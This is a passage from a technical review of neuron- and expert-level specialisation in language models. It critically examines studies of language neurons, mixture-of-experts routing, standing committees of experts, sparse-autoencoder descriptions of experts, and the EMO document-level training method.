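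They also cite the small overlap between the language groups as evidence of separate modules. The highest overlap between two languages was 0.0029, measured as a fraction of the neurons in either group. But a neuron's shares add up to 1, so a high share for one domain leaves little for the others, and the groups would overlap very little even if the model had no modules. Two random groups, each with 2% of the neurons, would be expected to overlap by about 0.010, more than three times the highest value for languages. The subject groups also overlapped very little, with no pair above 0.0015 except biomedicine and elementary science, at 0.0162. Low overlap therefore cannot explain why removing neurons had selective effects for languages but not for subjects.

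The removals themselves are better evidence, but their effects were less even than the paper suggests by calling the subject matrices "flat". Removing a subject's neurons lowered accuracy on that subject by an average of 12.1 to 18.1 percentage points, depending on the model, and on other subjects by 3.1 to 7.6 points. Much of this difference may come from one group, since removing the elementary-science neurons harmed every subject, while removing any of the other three groups harmed other subjects about as much as its own. So there is some sign of selectivity for subjects, though far less than for languages.

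The two sets of matrices are also hard to compare because Armstrong's team measured the loss on continuous text for languages but accuracy on multiple-choice questions for subjects. The loss can reveal small changes in every prediction, while a model can still give the right letter on a multiple-choice question even if its predictions have become much worse. A fairer comparison would measure the loss on continuous text about biology or history.

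Neurons, like the layers that Li and Subramani ablated, can be necessary for a domain without being specific to it. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that removing the 10% of neurons ranked highest for a domain caused large losses on that domain's tasks, while removing the 10% with the lowest importance across all domains had little effect. The highest-ranked neurons for a domain could include some that other domains also needed, which a search based on shares would miss.

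### How concentrated the damage is

*Decodable But Not Detachable* reports two figures for the damage that removing 2% of the neurons does to a language, as a share of the maximum. The figure is about 94% across all the languages and models in its list of contributions, but an average of 72% in its results section. The 94% figure is close to the result for Chinese in Mistral-7B, where removing 2% caused 8.58 nats of damage and the curve levelled off at 9.03. The 72% figure is more likely to describe a typical language, as the curves for English rose more slowly in all three models.

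Both figures depend on the random control. The maximum comes from testing removals of up to 20% of the neurons, and removing a random 20% probably damages performance in every language considerably. The paper subtracts that damage, so the curve could level off even if further removals were still taking out neurons the model needs for the language.

The paper also argues that larger models depend more on their language neurons, because the average damage rises from 1.82 nats per token in the smallest model to 3.37 in the largest. But there are only three models, each from a different developer. They also divide text into tokens differently, so a nat per token is not quite the same amount of damage in each model.

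### Code neurons and arithmetic

Armstrong and colleagues also tested whether the neurons for one domain mattered for another ability. They removed each language's neurons and gave the models school mathematics problems written in English. The table shows the percentage of problems the models solved.

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 37.3% | 40.7% |
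| Random | 36.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% |
| English | 37.3% | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| Spanish | 32.0% | 29.3% | 30.7% |
| Chinese | 34.7% | 19.3% | 34.7% |
| Code | 18.7% | 5.3% | 18.0% |

Removing the code neurons did the most harm in every model, lowering the score by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random neurons did. Compared with the intact models, the scores fell by 12.0, 32.0 and 22.7 points. These figures differ because removing random neurons also changed the score by 5 to 8 points, and in Qwen the score rose.

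Each score is based on 150 problems and has a standard error of about 4 points, so a loss of 16 points is unlikely to be due to chance. But the team used one random set of neurons, and another might shift the exact figures by several points. Differences as small as those for Spanish mean very little.

The loss supports a connection between code and arithmetic, but it doesn't show what the shared neurons do. Python programs and solutions to mathematics problems both contain many digits, equals signs and operators, which are rare in the English, Spanish and Chinese samples. The code neurons might therefore handle numerical notation more than reasoning. Han and colleagues provide some evidence for a deeper connection. In their larger models, the neurons that mattered most for arithmetic overlapped considerably with those for predicting the output of code, and the arithmetic tasks included sums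 written in words as well as digits.

Programming languages also differ in how separate their neurons are. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, applied LAPE to 11 programming languages and English. For most of the programming languages in Llama-3.1-8B, removing a language's neurons harmed that language more than the others. The difference was smaller for C# and Java, which have much in common with other languages. In CodeLlama-7B, a model trained mostly on code, only the English neurons were clearly separate.

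### Whether training data explains the difference

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee propose that dedicated neurons form "where and only where" the training data was already modular at the level of tokens. Chinese and English text use mostly different tokens, so training on Chinese would repeatedly adjust one set of neurons and leave those for English mostly unchanged. Biology and physics texts share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so training on either would adjust mostly the same neurons.

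Other studies support the idea that language neurons depend on tokens. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) used LAPE to find neurons for languages such as Hindi, first in their usual script and then in the Latin alphabet. The two sets usually overlapped by less than 0.3, although the words were the same. The neurons for the romanized text also had almost no overlap with those for English. Shuffling the words in each sentence changed the sets much less, and the overlap often stayed above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. The results for C# and Java also fit this explanation, since programming languages share many keywords.

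But some language neurons might duplicate work that the model could have shared across languages. Howe and Wingate (2026) found in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* that models can fail to connect different presentations of the same concept, such as a fact stated in English and in Swahili. In the worst case, a model learns a separate internal representation for each presentation.

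The "only where" part of the proposal is harder to defend. Han's team found partly separate neurons for physical and social reasoning, although both sets of tasks used ordinary English. Removing the neurons for a physical reasoning task lowered accuracy by 16.0% on other physical tasks and by 4.1% on tasks in other domains. They chose neurons by estimating how much each one contributed to the difference between two nearly identical questions with different answers. This largely removes the influence of common words, which dilute an average over all tokens. Their models were also much larger, so either the method or model size could explain the separation they found within English.

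Armstrong's team did not train any models or change any training data, so they did not test their explanation directly. They cite the arithmetic results as indirect support. Removing Chinese neurons lowered the score more than removing random neurons did, by 10.0 points in Llama and 1.3 points in Qwen, but caused no extra loss in Mistral. They attribute this to differences in how much Chinese mathematics they presume the models saw in training. However, Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, so one would expect it to have seen the most Chinese mathematics and lost the most points.

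A direct test would be to train two small models on the same English texts, but encode the biology texts for one model with a separate set of tokens, as if they were written in another script. If the explanation is right, only that model should develop neurons whose removal worsens its performance on biology texts but not on other texts.

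## Whether experts in mixture-of-experts models specialise by subject

Ordinary language models develop language neurons without anyone planning them, whereas the designers of a mixture-of-experts model divide each feed-forward layer into experts in advance. Research from 2026 suggests that few of these experts match a subject such as biology or law, although some developers have reported specialisation of this kind. Experts do specialise in certain words, languages and narrow patterns in text, but the same expert often covers several unrelated ones.

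### How the router chooses

The router gives each expert a score for the current token. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, write the output of a mixture-of-experts layer as

MoE(x) = Σ softmax(r(x))ᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where x is the token's hidden state, r(x) is the list of router scores, and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. The softmax turns the scores into shares, and the sum covers only the k experts with the highest scores.

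Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two of them for each token. If the router scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1, the softmax gives shares of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The first two experts run, and the layer's output is 0.64 × E₁(x) + 0.24 × E₂(x). Some models rescale the chosen shares so they add up to 1, which here would give 0.73 and 0.27.

Every layer has its own router and its own experts. OLMoE-1B-7B, which Muennighoff's team trained, has 64 experts in each layer and runs 8 of them on each token, so it uses 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters per token.

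Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others get little training. Developers usually prevent this with a load-balancing loss, a penalty for uneven use that they add to the model's prediction error. In OLMoE, this penalty has a weight of 0.01. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick analyse a simplified version:

L = Σᵢ (sᵢ − 1/E)²

Here E is the number of experts, and sᵢ is the average share that expert i receives over a batch of training text. With four experts, average shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.05, and equal shares give zero.

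This penalty can allow or discourage specialisation by subject, depending on the batch. If a batch contains equal amounts of biology, law, code and recipes, the router can send each subject to its own expert without penalty. If the batch contains only biology, the same arrangement sends everything to one expert, and the penalty reaches its maximum of 0.75. Training then pushes the router to spread biology over all four experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite an earlier experiment in which models balanced over small batches lost their specialisation and used the same experts whatever the topic. Other researchers have changed the training so that experts group by subject.

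### What developers found in their own models

Muennighoff and colleagues report that OLMoE's experts specialise both by domain and by vocabulary, and that any two experts are rarely active together. DeepSeek-V3's developers also found that different kinds of text activated markedly different experts in their much larger model. Developers compare which experts different texts activate mainly to check that the experts have not become copies of one another, which would waste the model's capacity.

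The developers of Mixtral-8x7B, an early open mixture-of-experts model, found little specialisation by subject. They measured how many of each expert's tokens came from each part of the Pile, such as arXiv papers or GitHub code. The proportions hardly varied between experts, and the developers concluded that routing followed syntax more than topic. One possible reason is that Mixtral has only eight experts per layer and runs two for each token, so an average expert handles a quarter of all tokens, far more than any one subject would supply. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest another reason, that Mixtral's developers probably created its experts by copying the feed-forward layers of an ordinary model.

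Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b, a newer model from OpenAI that runs 4 of 32 experts. They used about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile and calculated

preference = (source's share of the expert's tokens) / (source's share of all tokens)

An expert's preference for a source is the source's share of the expert's tokens divided by its share of the text. If code makes up 8% of the text but 24% of an expert's tokens, the preference is 3. Most values were close to 1 in an early, a middle and a late layer, though some of the randomly chosen experts in the plots had strong preferences for GitHub or arXiv. So a few experts may favour code or research papers, but most do not favour any of the 16 sources. This is only an approximate test of specialisation by subject, because a source such as web pages covers many subjects.

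*OpenMoE* (2024) had already found that experts in its models specialised little by programming language, more by natural language, and a great deal by token. Certain tokens went to the same few experts whatever the context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think this happened because the models were trained too little. They found that in the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to much the same experts in everyday text as in text about code, but in later layers the experts increasingly differed.

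### A standing committee of experts

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the most active experts on physics questions were nearly the same as those on law questions. If experts specialised by subject, the two sets would differ. The team studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B using MMLU, and sorted its exam subjects into nine groups, such as physics, humanities, and business and law.

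For each group of subjects, they averaged every expert's routing share and listed the k experts with the highest averages, where k is the number of experts the model runs per token. They measured the overlap between different groups' lists as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of eight experts with seven in common have an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78. The average overlap was about 0.87 in all three models. Two random lists of eight from 64 experts would share about one expert, an overlap of about 0.07.

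Wang, Xu and colleagues call the experts at the core of these lists a standing committee. They select experts that are on the list for more than 80% of the subject groups, then discard any candidate if another has both a higher average rank and a steadier rank. This left one to five experts per layer, which together received up to 70.5% of the routing weight. The committees are small partly because of this definition. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it excluded two experts that were on the list for all nine subject groups.

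They also report Gini coefficients of 0.896 for OLMoE, 0.921 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.947 for Qwen3. A Gini coefficient is 0 if every expert receives the same weight and close to 1 if a few receive nearly all of it. But if a router picks k of E experts and unselected experts count as zero, the coefficient for any single token is at least 1 − k/E, which is 0.875, 0.906 and 0.938 for these models. The measured values are only slightly higher, so they add little to the finding that different subjects used the same experts.

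### Whether the last token exaggerates the overlap

Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the router's choices only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same word, such as "Answer:", and the model must then give a letter. The hidden state at that token may therefore depend more on the format than on the subject, as it did in the pilot experiment by Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee.

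The usage figures for OLMoE support the same conclusion. In a typical layer, the questions used only 12–20% of the experts, or about 8 to 13 of 64. OLMoE's training penalised such uneven use, so these experts are unlikely to handle most tokens in ordinary text. Routing at the last token of an exam question is probably unusual. The router could send "mitochondria" and "plaintiff" to quite different experts earlier in the question, and measuring only the last token would miss this.

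Averaging could also hide narrower specialists. Suppose one expert runs only for genetics questions, which make up a tenth of the biomedical group. Its average share would probably be too low for the list, even if the model always used it for genetics.

Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested web pages from C4 to show that the committee did not depend on multiple-choice questions. They used 1,000 texts in ten languages and found committees of one to four experts that received 12% to 66% of the routing weight. This suggests that concentrated routing is not limited to exam questions. But the test covered only DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and it compared four groups of languages, not subjects. They also do not report the overlap between the groups, so there is no figure to compare with 0.87.

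The members of the committees changed too. The team lists web-text committees for 14 layers, with 28 members in total. Only 8 of these were also on the exam committee for the same layer, though random choice would produce about one match. Some experts therefore seem to matter for very different kinds of text, but most of the committee's membership depends on the text.

The committees matter for answering exam questions. When the team blocked one layer's committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, accuracy fell from 39% to 12% for an early layer, 9% for a middle layer and 3% for a late one. The share of questions left unanswered rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model seems to have lost the ability to answer in the right form, and we cannot tell how much knowledge it lost. The team did not block other experts that were used equally often, so we also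 cannot tell whether the committee is special. Like the super experts, it may be needed for every kind of task without specialising in any.

### Similar hidden states get similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain routing by the geometry of hidden states. A router multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, so two tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores. More precisely, the difference between their scores cannot exceed the difference between their hidden states multiplied by the router's sensitivity, plus a remainder:

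‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ × ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

P is the router's matrix, and hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states of two tokens. Π keeps only the main directions in which hidden states vary, and I − Π keeps the rest. ‖PΠ‖ is the router's greatest sensitivity to a change in the main directions. If nearly all the variation is in those directions, the last term is small.

Tokens with very different hidden states can also get similar router scores, because some differences don't affect the scores. Suppose hidden states have three entries, and a router with two experts uses the first entry as one expert's score and the second as the other's. The hidden states (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −5) are very different, but both get scores of 2 and 1. In all five models the team tested, tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, and tokens with different hidden states sometimes did too.

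Similar scores can still lead to different experts, because a tiny change can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores. When the team kept only 1,200 of the 2,048 directions in the hidden states, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. The choice of the last few experts may therefore depend on minor details of the hidden state.

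The geometry may also explain standing committees. If all hidden states share a component, it adds a fixed amount to each expert's score, whatever the text, and the experts that gain most will run for almost any text. A load-balancing loss works against this. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove, for a simplified loss and small scores, that the penalty is lowest when the shared component raises every expert's score equally and so does not affect which experts are chosen. They found signs of this equalising in gpt-oss-20b, but not in two models whose developers had balanced the experts without such a loss.

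This account allows for coarse specialisation. The team compared 100 web texts with 100 mathematical ones and found that texts with similar hidden states used similar experts. Pairs of texts from different collections had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same collection. Routing can therefore differ between mathematics and general web text even if no expert exists specifically to do mathematics.

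### Three routing patterns that are hard to interpret

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also found three patterns that a simple division by subject would not predict. In one experiment, they took solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 different models, and seem to have run them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of expert use. These sets overlapped by about 60% when different models had written solutions to the same problem. That was no more than when one model had written solutions to different problems, and much less than when one model had made repeated attempts at the same problem.

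The writer's style therefore seems to affect routing about as much as the choice of problem does. But all the solutions are mathematical, so we can't tell from this experiment whether mathematics uses different experts from law. An overlap of 60% is also hard to judge without a baseline. If each list contained a random half of the experts, the expected overlap would be about 33%.

A second pattern is that expert use while the model reads a prompt does not predict expert use while it writes the answer. The team gave Ling-mini pairs of related requests, such as explaining one concept in plain language and in mathematical language. Expert use was almost identical while the model read the two prompts in a pair. Once it began to write, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and fell sharply for others.

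The third pattern appeared in the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, where unrelated prompts, such as a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon, used nearly the same experts. The team then kept only the 12 of 32 experts in each of the last two layers that were most active on a single paragraph they had written. The loss on prompts about four topics rose by less than 10%. But when they included the model's answers in the text, removing the same 20 experts did much more damage.

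This is probably because gpt-oss-20b starts its answers with similar phrases, such as "We need to". By the last layers, the hidden states may represent this coming phrase more than the prompt. ERNIE-4.5, which does not write out its reasoning first, did not have the same problem. For gpt-oss-20b at least, routing at the end of a prompt is a poor guide to how the model processes a subject, which is another reason to doubt the 0.87 figure from the committee study.

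### Sparse autoencoders

One expert may respond to several things, so Lasy and colleagues first split hidden states into simpler features using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that researchers train on a model's hidden states. In the version they used, it computes

z = TopK(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂z + b

where x is a hidden state, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and b and c are learned constants. The vector z has many more entries than x, but TopK keeps only the largest few and sets the others to zero. Each entry of z that remains multiplies one column of W₂, and the sum of these columns, plus b, is the reconstruction x̂. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to represent one recognisable feature.

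A sparse autoencoder can undo superposition. In the earlier example of three colours that share two neurons, an autoencoder with one feature per colour would turn the two values for pure green into a single active feature. For gpt-oss-20b, Lasy and colleagues used autoencoders with 131,072 features, of which 64 or 128 are active on each token. The autoencoders' errors affect the method's results, and in the worst of the five layers they tested, the autoencoders failed to reproduce about a fifth of the variation in the hidden states.

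### Eleven clusters among twenty features

To find the features that lead the router to choose an expert, Lasy and colleagues calculated a margin for each token:

margin = (expert's score) − (kth-highest score among the other experts)

The expert runs if its margin, its score minus the score it has to beat, is positive. If the two scores are 2.0 and 1.5, the margin is 0.5, and removing a feature that contributes 0.8 to the margin would stop the expert from running. The team estimated each feature's contribution using gradients. They preferred features that contribute more when the expert runs than when it doesn't, and assigned each feature to at most one expert.

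They then took the top 20 features for each expert, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single narrow speciality would have all 20 features in one cluster. If the features were spread at random over 50 equal clusters, they would fall into

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

clusters on average. The actual averages were 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, each for one late layer.

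Lasy and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in collections of unrelated features, much as a neuron in superposition can represent several. One expert in gpt-oss-20b responded to words for injuries, computer code, the endings of brand names and electronic components. Another responded to spices and herbs, and to certain commands in the C programming language. This could be efficient, because recipes and C programs rarely occur together and one expert could handle both without confusing them. Load balancing over small batches would also lead experts to take on unrelated features, because it makes the router less likely to send a whole subject to one expert.

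An average of 11 clusters also shows some coherence, as the team acknowledges, since it is well below 16.6. It is even compatible with a dominant theme. If 10 of an expert's 20 features were about medicine and the other 10 each belonged to a different cluster, the count would be 11. Predicting one cluster is also very strict for a subject specialist, since a biology expert's features for cells, diseases and plants could fall into three clusters.

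The method assigns each feature to only one expert, which may make experts look more varied than they are, because an expert can lose features in its main area to another expert and have its list filled with less relevant ones. But the figure of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size. If the clusters are unequal, random features would fall into fewer of them, so some of the apparent coherence may be due to cluster size. Shuffling the real features between experts would give a fairer baseline.

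### How well descriptions predict routing

Lasy and colleagues also tested whether descriptions built from these features could predict routing. They had one language model describe each expert using up to 45 features. They then had a second model use the description to judge whether the expert would run in each of 100 short passages, 15 of which activated it. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision and recall with the same formula that Le and Li used for language neurons. Precision here is the share of "active" answers that are right, and recall is the share of active passages that the second model identifies.

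| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions from autoencoder features | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

In gpt-oss-20b, the token lists were barely better than always answering "active". Descriptions of several features did much better, which supports the idea that a typical expert has several specialities. But the descriptions are far from complete. In the version with 64 active features per token, the judge found 64% of the active passages, and fewer than half of its "active" answers were right.

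The hidden states contain more information about routing than the descriptions capture. A simple classifier that used the autoencoder features directly had an F1 of 0.73 in a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b. Its score fell to 0.19 when it used only the strongest feature on each token, so routing seems to depend on many features at once. Routing is easier to predict from the current token alone in OLMoE, where a classifier had an F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.30 in gpt-oss-20b. This fits the vocabulary specialisation that Muennighoff and colleagues reported.

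### Evidence that experts have clear roles

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) are more optimistic in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They argue that experts have narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. To identify these tasks, they collected the passages where an expert's output was largest and had a language model describe what the passages had in common. Some of the tasks are close to subjects. One OLMoE expert works mostly on patents and legal documents, and one in Qwen3 responds to the provinces and districts of Iran.

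Another language model then used the descriptions to identify passages that activated the expert, and most experts scored above 0.8. These scores are not comparable with those from RouterInterp. Half of the passages in this test activated the expert, so always answering "active" would score 0.67, and the expert was especially active in those passages. On Lasy and colleagues' harder test, descriptions from this method scored only 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE. The method may describe an expert's most obvious role well but miss its others.

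Herbst and colleagues also wrote new sentences to test the descriptions. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, an expert that completes idioms should run at the second "the" and make "room" more likely. They tested 30 OLMoE experts on 20 sentences each. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the target word. Only eight experts in a layer run at a time, so one picked at random would be among them about one time in eight. The descriptions therefore predict when experts run.

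In the control test, which used sentences written for other experts, the expert was inactive in 80% of cases. A randomly chosen expert would be inactive in 87.5% of cases, so this result is no evidence that experts stay inactive outside their own roles.

They also measured how unevenly experts promote different groups of words. Experts looked more specialised with the vocabulary divided into 5,000 small groups than into 10 large ones, which the team takes as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. But smaller groups tend to give higher scores on such a measure anyway, because merging groups can only hide differences.

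### Very small experts

Stronger causal evidence comes from Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*. They trained models with 76 to 84 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. Each of the eight layers had 1,024 experts, and each expert computed

wᵢ × uᵢ × SiLU(dᵢ · h)

where h is the hidden state, dᵢ is the one direction the expert responds to, uᵢ is the one direction it adds to the hidden state, and wᵢ is its routing weight. Apart from the routing weight, such an expert is a single neuron.

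To find out what each expert does, the researchers listed the ten words that its output direction makes most likely. About 15% of the 8,192 experts were clear specialists, with all ten words in one category. One promoted "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another "London", "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome". About 65% were moderately mixed. The rest either turned one kind of word into another, such as a verb stem into an ending, or handled very common tokens and leftover symbols.

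Ternovtsii and Bilak then changed the routing while the model ran. Steering the routing towards an expert for time words raised their probability on 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%. Blocking a time expert lowered the probability of time words by 33.7%, and blocking a geography expert lowered the probability of place words by 23.2%. Blocking experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the model rarely used those experts on the test prompts.

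Blocking random experts also had no effect, but this is a weak control because the model runs only about 1% of a layer's experts for each token and would rarely have used the blocked ones. Rewriting the geography expert's output gave better evidence of separate roles, since it cut the probability of place words by 45.8% and left unrelated prompts unchanged.

These experts come close to passing the tests of selectivity, necessity and low damage elsewhere, at least for a few categories of words. But these categories, such as numbers and capital cities, are much narrower than subjects. The models are also tiny, and Ternovtsii and Bilak do not claim that the results extend to large models or to experts with many neurons. An expert with thousands of neurons could perform far more unrelated functions.

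### Which kinds of specialisation survive

The evidence is strongest that experts specialise by token and by narrow pattern. This specialisation appears in OpenMoE, OLMoE and the very small experts, and the descriptions by Herbst and colleagues and by Lasy and colleagues both predict routing better than chance. Experts also seem to specialise by language, which fits the evidence for language neurons in ordinary models. There is little evidence that a typical expert covers one subject and nothing else. Experts such as the one for patents and law may be exceptions, or their descriptions may leave out other roles.

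Experts are not interchangeable, however. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) summarised the hidden states that each expert receives by their 128 main directions. In six models, these directions differed between experts only about as much as they varied among the inputs of a single expert. But the experts that the router chose matched a token's hidden state better than other experts of similar popularity. With those other experts, the unexplained part of the hidden state was typically 28% larger. Experts therefore seem to work on overlapping kinds of input, while the router still picks suitable ones for each token.

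A subject could also correspond to a combination of experts. In each layer, OLMoE can choose 8 of 64 experts in about 4.4 billion ways, so biology and law could use recognisably different combinations even if every expert were used for both. Lasy and colleagues suggest that such combinations may be easier to interpret than single experts. They also cite a study that removed half of a model's experts and preserved most of its ability to write code. This is some evidence that a large group of experts can do one job without the rest, but it doesn't show that the group is useless for other jobs.

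## Training a model so that its experts can be used separately

The studies of experts described so far looked for modules in models that nobody had trained to contain them. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, instead trained a mixture-of-experts model to form groups of experts that could work without the others. With only a quarter of its experts, the model (also called EMO) did almost as well as with all of them, while an ordinary model with the same architecture and training text did much worse when reduced in the same way. This is good evidence that training can produce groups of experts that work alone. It is less clear whether each group is necessary for its own subject, because the team did not test removing only that group.

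### One pool of experts for each document

An ordinary router chooses experts for each token separately, so the tokens of one article may together use nearly all the experts. In EMO's training, the router must choose experts for all the tokens of a document from one shared pool. Most documents stay on one subject, so this should make the router more likely to use the same experts for text on the same subject.

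The router selects the pool itself. In each layer, it averages its probabilities pₜ over the document's T tokens and takes the d experts with the highest averages:

pool = top d experts by (1/T) Σₜ pₜ

Suppose a layer has five experts and runs two per token, the pool size is three, and a document consists of three tokens:

| Token | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
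| cell | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| divides | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The pool is A, B and C. An ordinary model would run E and B on "the", but E is outside the pool, so this model runs B and C instead. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1 within the pool, which gives B a weight of 0.20/0.45, or 0.44, and C a weight of 0.33. An expert that handled only words like "the" would often be outside the pool, so the experts that serve biology texts have to learn to process common words too.

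The training uses document boundaries instead of subject labels. Earlier projects sorted the training text into fixed domains, such as mathematics and code, and trained separate experts on each. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train separately, merge together*, describe a related approach for the later stages of training, in which developers train experts separately and then merge them. Wang, Bhagia and Min object that domain labels are often ambiguous, and that fixed domains make it unclear which experts to use for a new domain.

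Some forerunners of EMO sent a whole text to the same expert. According to *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), researchers observed in 2024 that this led experts to specialise by topic, while routing each token separately often led them to specialise in shallow features of grammar. EMO is less strict, since it can still send tokens to different experts within the pool.

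The pool size d varies randomly across documents, from the number of experts that run per token to the total number available. In a preliminary experiment with a fixed pool of 32, the model scored 36.6% on MMLU's exam questions with 32 experts and 33.6% with all 128. With random pool sizes, it scored 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all 128. The average pool contains about half of the experts, so the restriction is loose for many documents.

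### Why the batch used for load balancing matters

The shared pool can conflict with the load-balancing loss. The pool confines each document to some of the experts, while balancing over a few documents spreads each of them over all the experts. Balancing over many documents avoids the conflict, because different documents can use different pools. Wang, Bhagia and Min found that training was unstable when they balanced over a few documents and stable when they balanced over many.

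Balancing over a few documents used to be the normal practice, mainly for technical reasons. Developers split each training batch among many processors, and each processor computes the loss on its own small share. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, point out that such a share often contains only a few texts, all from the same domain. The loss is

E × Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

where E is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that use expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. Qiu's team had the processors combine their values of fᵢ, which requires exchanging only one number per expert, so the loss covered the whole batch.

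Balancing over the whole batch made the experts more specialised than balancing over small shares of it. Many experts then ran on more than 20% of the tokens in mathematics, whereas with small shares no expert ran on more than 15% of the tokens in mathematics or code, and the model used its experts about equally often on literature. In a model with 15 billion parameters, balancing over the whole batch also improved perplexity from 5.778 to 5.603 and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 48.1% to 54.3%.

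The improvement might also have come from the larger batch giving a more precise estimate of how often each expert runs. To test this, Qiu and colleagues computed the loss on a random sample of the whole batch, the same size as one processor's share. In a smaller model, this gave a perplexity of 8.041, compared with 8.038 for the whole batch and 8.167 for ordinary small shares. The variety of the text therefore matters much more than the amount. The team measured only how often experts ran, so the results show that experts became more selective but not that they could work alone.

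The proof by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick that balancing makes a router ignore directions shared by the hidden states offers a possible explanation. They write each hidden state in a batch as μ + ξᵢ, where μ is common to all the tokens and the ξᵢ average to zero. When the router's scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear, and the average share of expert e is approximately

1/E + (μ's score for e − μ's average score over all experts) / E

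The shares are equal only if μ gives every expert the same score, in which case μ doesn't affect which experts run. In a batch that contains only biology, μ includes whatever distinguishes biology from other subjects, so balancing trains the router not to choose experts by subject. In a varied batch, μ includes only what all the subjects have in common. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also suggest that when μ keeps changing from one small batch to the next, it is harder for the router to learn which directions are informative. They did not train models to test this explanation.

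### What the full model loses

EMO has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion of them per token. Each layer has 128 experts, including one that always runs, and the router activates eight per token. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained EMO and the ordinary model on the same 1 trillion tokens, followed by a final stage of 50 billion. They then tested both models with all their experts:

| Test | Ordinary model | EMO |
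|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO did slightly worse than the other model on everything except MMLU, though the team describes the two as equally good. Taken alone, the difference on GSM8K could be chance. But when the team trained both kinds of model on only 130 billion tokens, EMO again did slightly better on MMLU and slightly worse on the other four. The shared pool therefore seems to reduce performance slightly.

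### Keeping only some of the experts

For the main test, Wang, Bhagia and Min divided the exam questions into subjects such as physics, history and law. They ran some questions from each subject through the model, ranked the experts in each layer by their average routing probability, and kept only the highest-ranked. With 25% of the experts left, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the ordinary model about 10. With 12.5% left, EMO lost about 3 points and the ordinary model about 15.

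A loss of 15 points left the ordinary model close to guessing on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Its written answers also broke down. With eight experts per layer, it answered one arithmetic problem by repeating "2005" more than 160 times, while EMO, also with eight, solved it. EMO also quickly fell to guessing when the team chose experts at random, so its success depended on which experts the team kept.

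The table shows EMO's scores without any retraining after the removal. The last column is for a model that had ordinary training on the first trillion tokens and used shared pools only for the final 50 billion.

| Experts kept per layer | EMO, MMLU | EMO, MMLU-Pro | EMO, GSM8K | Shared pools only at the end, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 | 41.3 |
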